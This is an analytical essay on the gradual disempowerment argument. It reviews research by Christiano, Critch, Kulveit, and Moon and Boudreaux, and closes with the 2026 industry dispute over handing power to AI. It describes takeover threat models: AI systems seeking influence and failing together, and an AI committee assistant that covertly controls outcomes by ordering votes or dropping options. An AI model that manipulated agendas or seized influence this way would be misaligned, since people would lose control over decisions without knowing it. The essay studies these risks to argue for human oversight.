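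The model's main outcome doesn't distinguish a defendant who flees the state from one who misses court because he couldn't find a babysitter. It also leaves out the effects of jail on a defendant, who may lose a job or plead guilty just to get home. Kleinberg and his colleagues knew judges might have other aims, so they also looked at rearrests, violent crime and racial disparities, and found that a model could improve on the judges there too. But rearrests partly reflect where the police patrol, and no dataset records everything a judge might reasonably care about.

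The model also ranks defendants by risk only to decide between release and jail, so its output will never include other options, such as sending a text message reminder. In a 2020 study in New York, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah found that these reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth among people summoned for minor offences.

The bail study is a good argument for letting a machine make the prediction. A legislature can still decide how many people to jail and for what kinds of risk. The result also makes the wider argument's first premise more plausible, because it shows that a conscientious court could have excellent reasons for a handover.

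### Getting what we can measure

In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what might happen if such handovers occurred everywhere. In his scenario, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, while everything else improves slowly. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

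At first people notice the difference and correct the measures, which works for a while. But the systems that run companies and public agencies gradually become too complicated for anyone to judge except by further measurements. Someone who senses that things are going wrong then has to argue against institutions that are doing well by every available measure.

The second half concerns systems that learn to seek influence because influence helps them succeed in training. They might behave well until a war or some other crisis, then fail together. The five premises do not depend on this scenario, which is closer to the UK government's route in which AI systems act against people.

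Facebook judged corrections to its engagement metric by that same metric, which is a small example of what Christiano feared. OpenAI's update that made its model more flattering is some evidence against his story, since users noticed a problem within days even though the company's metrics looked good. His story depends on faults that neither metrics nor users reveal. For instance, a patient who receives poor treatment for a rare disease may never learn that a better one existed.

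A more recent objection is that AI systems no longer need such crude targets. A housing office can now tell a language model to put the most dangerous repairs first, and the model will rank a gas leak above a dripping tap. Christiano's essay predates this improvement. But developers still train models partly on results they can score, such as whether code passes its tests, and managers still judge the models by figures. The low cheating rates of the best coding agents suggest that developers can remove much of the problem where they can detect it. The second premise is therefore most plausible for work whose quality nobody can check.

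### Companies that run without people

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, describes failures that no single person or machine causes. In one story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies buy software that does the work of managers. The most automated companies grow fastest and increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that supplies its own materials, machines and energy and needs nothing from outside. The companies' boards cannot follow what the companies are doing. By the time people are sure that the web's aims conflict with their own, it is too well protected and too necessary to shut down. It slowly uses up the land, water and air that people need.

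Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues regardless of which participants carry out its parts. If one company's directors insist on understanding every contract, a less careful rival takes the company's customers. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives an everyday example of the same pressure. The owner of a hammer factory likes the staff and has known their families for years, but a competitor buys robots that make cheaper hammers, so the owner must replace the staff or go out of business.

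The end of Critch's story is harder to accept than the beginning. If every automated company served its shareholders, it is not obvious why the shareholders would end up without drinking water. They could spend their profits on whatever they valued, including slower and safer companies. Critch's outcome requires that careful companies grow much more slowly than careless ones and that governments be unable to hold all companies to the same rules.

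Suppose two companies start at the same size, but only one checks its AI systems carefully. The other grows by 10% a year. If the checks slow the careful company's growth by one percentage point, it still has 45% of their combined business after 20 years. If they slow it by five points, it has 28%. These figures are invented, but they show why oversight methods that slow growth less would weaken the third premise, even if competition stayed just as fierce.

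AI companies describe themselves as caught in this kind of race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow down on their own. According to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and wanted to stay ahead of Chinese rivals. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues in *The Silent Consensus* that market competition pushes the owners of companies to give up control.

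Some restraint is still possible. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model in November without waiting for anyone else. But a six-week delay is limited evidence that a company could sustain one of several years.

### Military rivalry

Governments have an even stronger reason not to fall behind. The United States has used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber work, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Officers may still choose the plan, but if an AI system drafts the options, it affects the decision before any officer sees those options.

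Anthropic refused to let the government use its existing models for autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it did so in the face of legal sanctions and at the risk of the company's future. Mills recounts that Amodei has also argued that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. The two positions are consistent, because one concerns today's models and the other a future threat. They also show how an adversary's decision to deploy such weapons could weaken a sincere refusal.

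Rivals sometimes agree on limits. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was only a statement, with no inspections, and it covers the military decision where haste is most dangerous. Agreement may be much harder on drones or logistics, where each side expects automation to bring an advantage and a mistake would be less catastrophic.

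### What people's work buys them

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have. They answer that people have explicit control over these institutions, such as through voting and consumer choice, and that the institutions need people. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, even if its leaders do not care about them.

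AI that can replace most human work would remove this second protection and might weaken the first. A company that earned its money without workers would have less reason to consider their interests, and could use the money to influence elections and public opinion. New laws could then make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without AI systems conspiring or suddenly becoming more capable.

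People are relatively disempowered when their share of influence shrinks, even if they are richer and healthier than ever, and absolutely disempowered when they can no longer secure what they need. Some people would happily accept relative disempowerment in exchange for long lives and no work. The risk is that their comfort would depend on institutions that no longer had any practical reason to provide it.

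In an interview with CBS News, Jan Kulveit compared such states to oil states. He said that governments that depend on oil revenue need little from most of their citizens and tend to be authoritarian. The comparison is useful because researchers can check it, but the evidence is disputed. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that there is a harmful effect from about 1980, after many governments had taken over oil revenues from foreign companies.

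If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the income from AI. But Kulveit's future state would not need people to staff its police and army, unlike an oil state, where those people can refuse orders.

Retired people also show that people who don't work can keep political influence. In many democracies they vote more than the young and have successfully defended their pensions. But they live among workers, many of whom are their children and expect to retire one day. No country has tried to maintain everyone's rights while needing hardly anyone's work. The fourth premise is plausible, but the historical comparisons are only partial.

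### A committee of three

"Influence" is vague, and people could lose a lot of it before agreeing on how to measure it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make it measurable with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions.

Their model depends on the idea of a decisive coalition. In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the whole group must prefer it too, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

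On a hypothetical village hall committee, the three members, Priya, Tom and Ines, decide by majority vote. Any two of them can carry a decision, so each pair is a minimal decisive coalition. The table shows what happens if AI systems take over some of the seats.

| Members | Pairs of people only | Mixed pairs | Pairs of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two people, one AI system | 1 | 2 | 0 |
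| One person, two AI systems | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If an AI system holds one of the committee's three seats, the two people can still outvote it if they agree. Once AI systems hold two seats, the remaining person needs at least one of their votes to pass anything. If both systems run on the same model and always vote the same way, her vote never matters. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises this concern on a much larger scale, where a few widely used models could in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make.

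The first path is the arrival of AI members, which Moon and Boudreaux call "AI enfranchisement". In the second, human disenfranchisement, people lose their places in the decision. The third, agenda control, is the hardest to see because the voters stay the same.

Suppose all three seats still belong to people, and the committee has money for a roof, a playground or a kitchen. These are their preferences:

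- Priya prefers the roof, then the playground, then the kitchen.
- Tom prefers the playground, then the kitchen, then the roof.
- Ines prefers the kitchen, then the roof, then the playground.

A committee is choosing between a roof, a playground and a kitchen. One majority prefers the roof to the playground, another prefers the playground to the kitchen, and a third prefers the kitchen to the roof. The AI assistant that prepares the committee's meetings puts two options to a vote, then sets the winner against the remaining one. The assistant has no vote, but it can produce any of the three results by choosing which pair goes first. If it starts with the playground and the kitchen, the playground wins and then loses to the roof. Starting with the roof and the playground leads to the kitchen, and starting with the kitchen and the roof leads to the playground.

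This trick works only when preferences go round in a circle. An assistant has more reliable control if it leaves the playground off the list, and the members may never find out. The analysts who followed their AI agent's choice of statistical method were in a somewhat similar position when they made their final recommendation.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Identifying a loss of human control also requires knowing who belongs to that coalition, which is why Moon and Boudreaux track its composition as well. A committee that must be unanimous, for example, also has just one minimal coalition, but it consists of all the members, and each of them has a veto.

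Real organisations do not publish lists of their decisive coalitions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching more practical signs, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the system handles. Overrides may become rarer because people are checking the system less carefully or because it has improved. Planting errors for people to catch, as proposed for AI companies' reviewers, could help distinguish the two.

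An organisation can use the mathematics to work out what to count, but nobody has yet collected the figures needed to tell whether real institutions are moving towards the end state, or how fast.

### Taking decisions back

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the process. The AI systems holding power would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. Christiano made a similar argument on the podcast AXRP (2021), comparing delegated AI systems to 100 billion employees. He said that once they exist, "the ship has sailed", because almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be a machine that did not want people to undo the change.

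The evidence on skills is mixed. Doctors in Poland may have become worse at finding growths after they began using AI. But organisations can recover a skill if they notice the loss in time. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015 because it worried about attacks on satellite navigation. It could do this because books and experienced navigators still existed. A hospital would have a harder time recovering the skill of reading scans without AI if its last radiologist who could do so had retired twenty years earlier.

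The expense and disruption of withdrawing an AI system may be the more common obstacle. The Australian government could have stopped Robodebt with a single instruction, since officials still knew how to check payslips. It would be harder to withdraw AI from an agency that had dismissed its caseworkers, given up their offices and promised decisions within a day. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making while it still has people who know how to do the work. Such a test would show which handovers are still easy to reverse. The fifth premise is weak for those handovers, but much stronger for systems that a country could not switch off without losing its food supply or electricity.

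### What today's failures can tell us

Some present failures are not evidence about the systems in this argument, which would be far more capable than a claims algorithm or an opioid score. We can learn almost nothing about the models of 2026 from Watson's trouble with medical notes, and even less about their successors. A formula that divides yearly income by 26 has little in common with a system that can do scientific research.

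The behaviour of the people around these systems is better evidence. An insurer that profits from short nursing home stays will have the same motive when it uses a better model. Officials can ignore a warning about any kind of software. Psychologists found automation bias with simple computer aids, and it also appears with language models. Normalisation of deviance also occurs where no computers are involved.

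More capable systems could make these problems better or worse. A patient with a good AI assistant could draft an appeal in minutes, which might have spared Dolores Millam's daughter some of her hundred phone calls. But a capable system could also hide its faults in ways a scoring formula could not. The largest step in the argument is still the one from single institutions to all of them. In each of these cases, outsiders could still investigate the organisation, sue it or vote out its leaders, whereas the argument concerns a world where those outsiders depend on AI too.

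In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that talk of future superintelligence makes AI products sound more powerful than they are and draws attention away from the people they harm now. Companies do have an interest in warnings that make their technology sound impressive, and regulators have limited time to divide between present and future harms.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments cannot show whether legislators or charities divide their attention the same way. But in this case the two concerns overlap a good deal. A right to appeal to a person who has the time and authority to reverse a decision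 would help patients now and preserve some of the human capacity that people could lose if the argument is right.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies quarrelled publicly in late 2026 over whether people should eventually hand over power. In October, OpenAI executive Dean Ball told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people in the industry did not necessarily think this was good, but shared "the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

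On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. Wang wanted the industry to leave its "default path" but, as The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out, did not say whether Meta was on it.

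OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made similar remarks earlier that month. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". He also said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

On 25 November Axios published Mills's report. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and collected statements by Amodei, including a February remark that people would want to hand AI decisions that lives depend on.

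Amodei replied the same day, in a statement NDTV Profit published in full, that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have always promised faster and better decisions, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished governing from completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program, where he thought more automation would often save lives. He still wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors, and thought society might need to slow or stop some deployments that destroy jobs.

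He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Those remarks mostly concern particular tasks, so they are compatible with Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, checked the denial against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent. Separately, several sources told Axios that support for a handover was common among Anthropic's staff, but nobody has published a count, and the company's competitors benefit from the story. Amodei also has an interest in denying it, because Anthropic's shares had gone on sale only a week earlier.

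Mowshowitz thinks the quarrel obscures a shared problem. He argues that most AI companies know people do not want a handover, but that none has a workable plan for building superintelligence without one. The only alternative he finds convincing is not to build it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a related objection to Amodei's appeal to democracy. It argues that a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build such systems, which nobody has done.

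The distinction between completing tasks and governing is clear between a self-driving car and an AI head of government, but much of what public bodies do lies in between. Robodebt's software completed a task by calculating overpayments, and in doing so exercised the government's power over everyone it billed. If AI systems draft the budget, select cases for inspection and write the options for ministers, each may be completing a task while together they do much of the governing.

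Amodei acknowledges countless hard cases. He expects society, governments, companies and individual consumers each to decide some of them, and thinks there should be no single decision-maker. Free societies usually adopt technologies this way, but it also means that nobody decides how much to delegate in total. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Setting those levels would at least require someone to decide on a limit.
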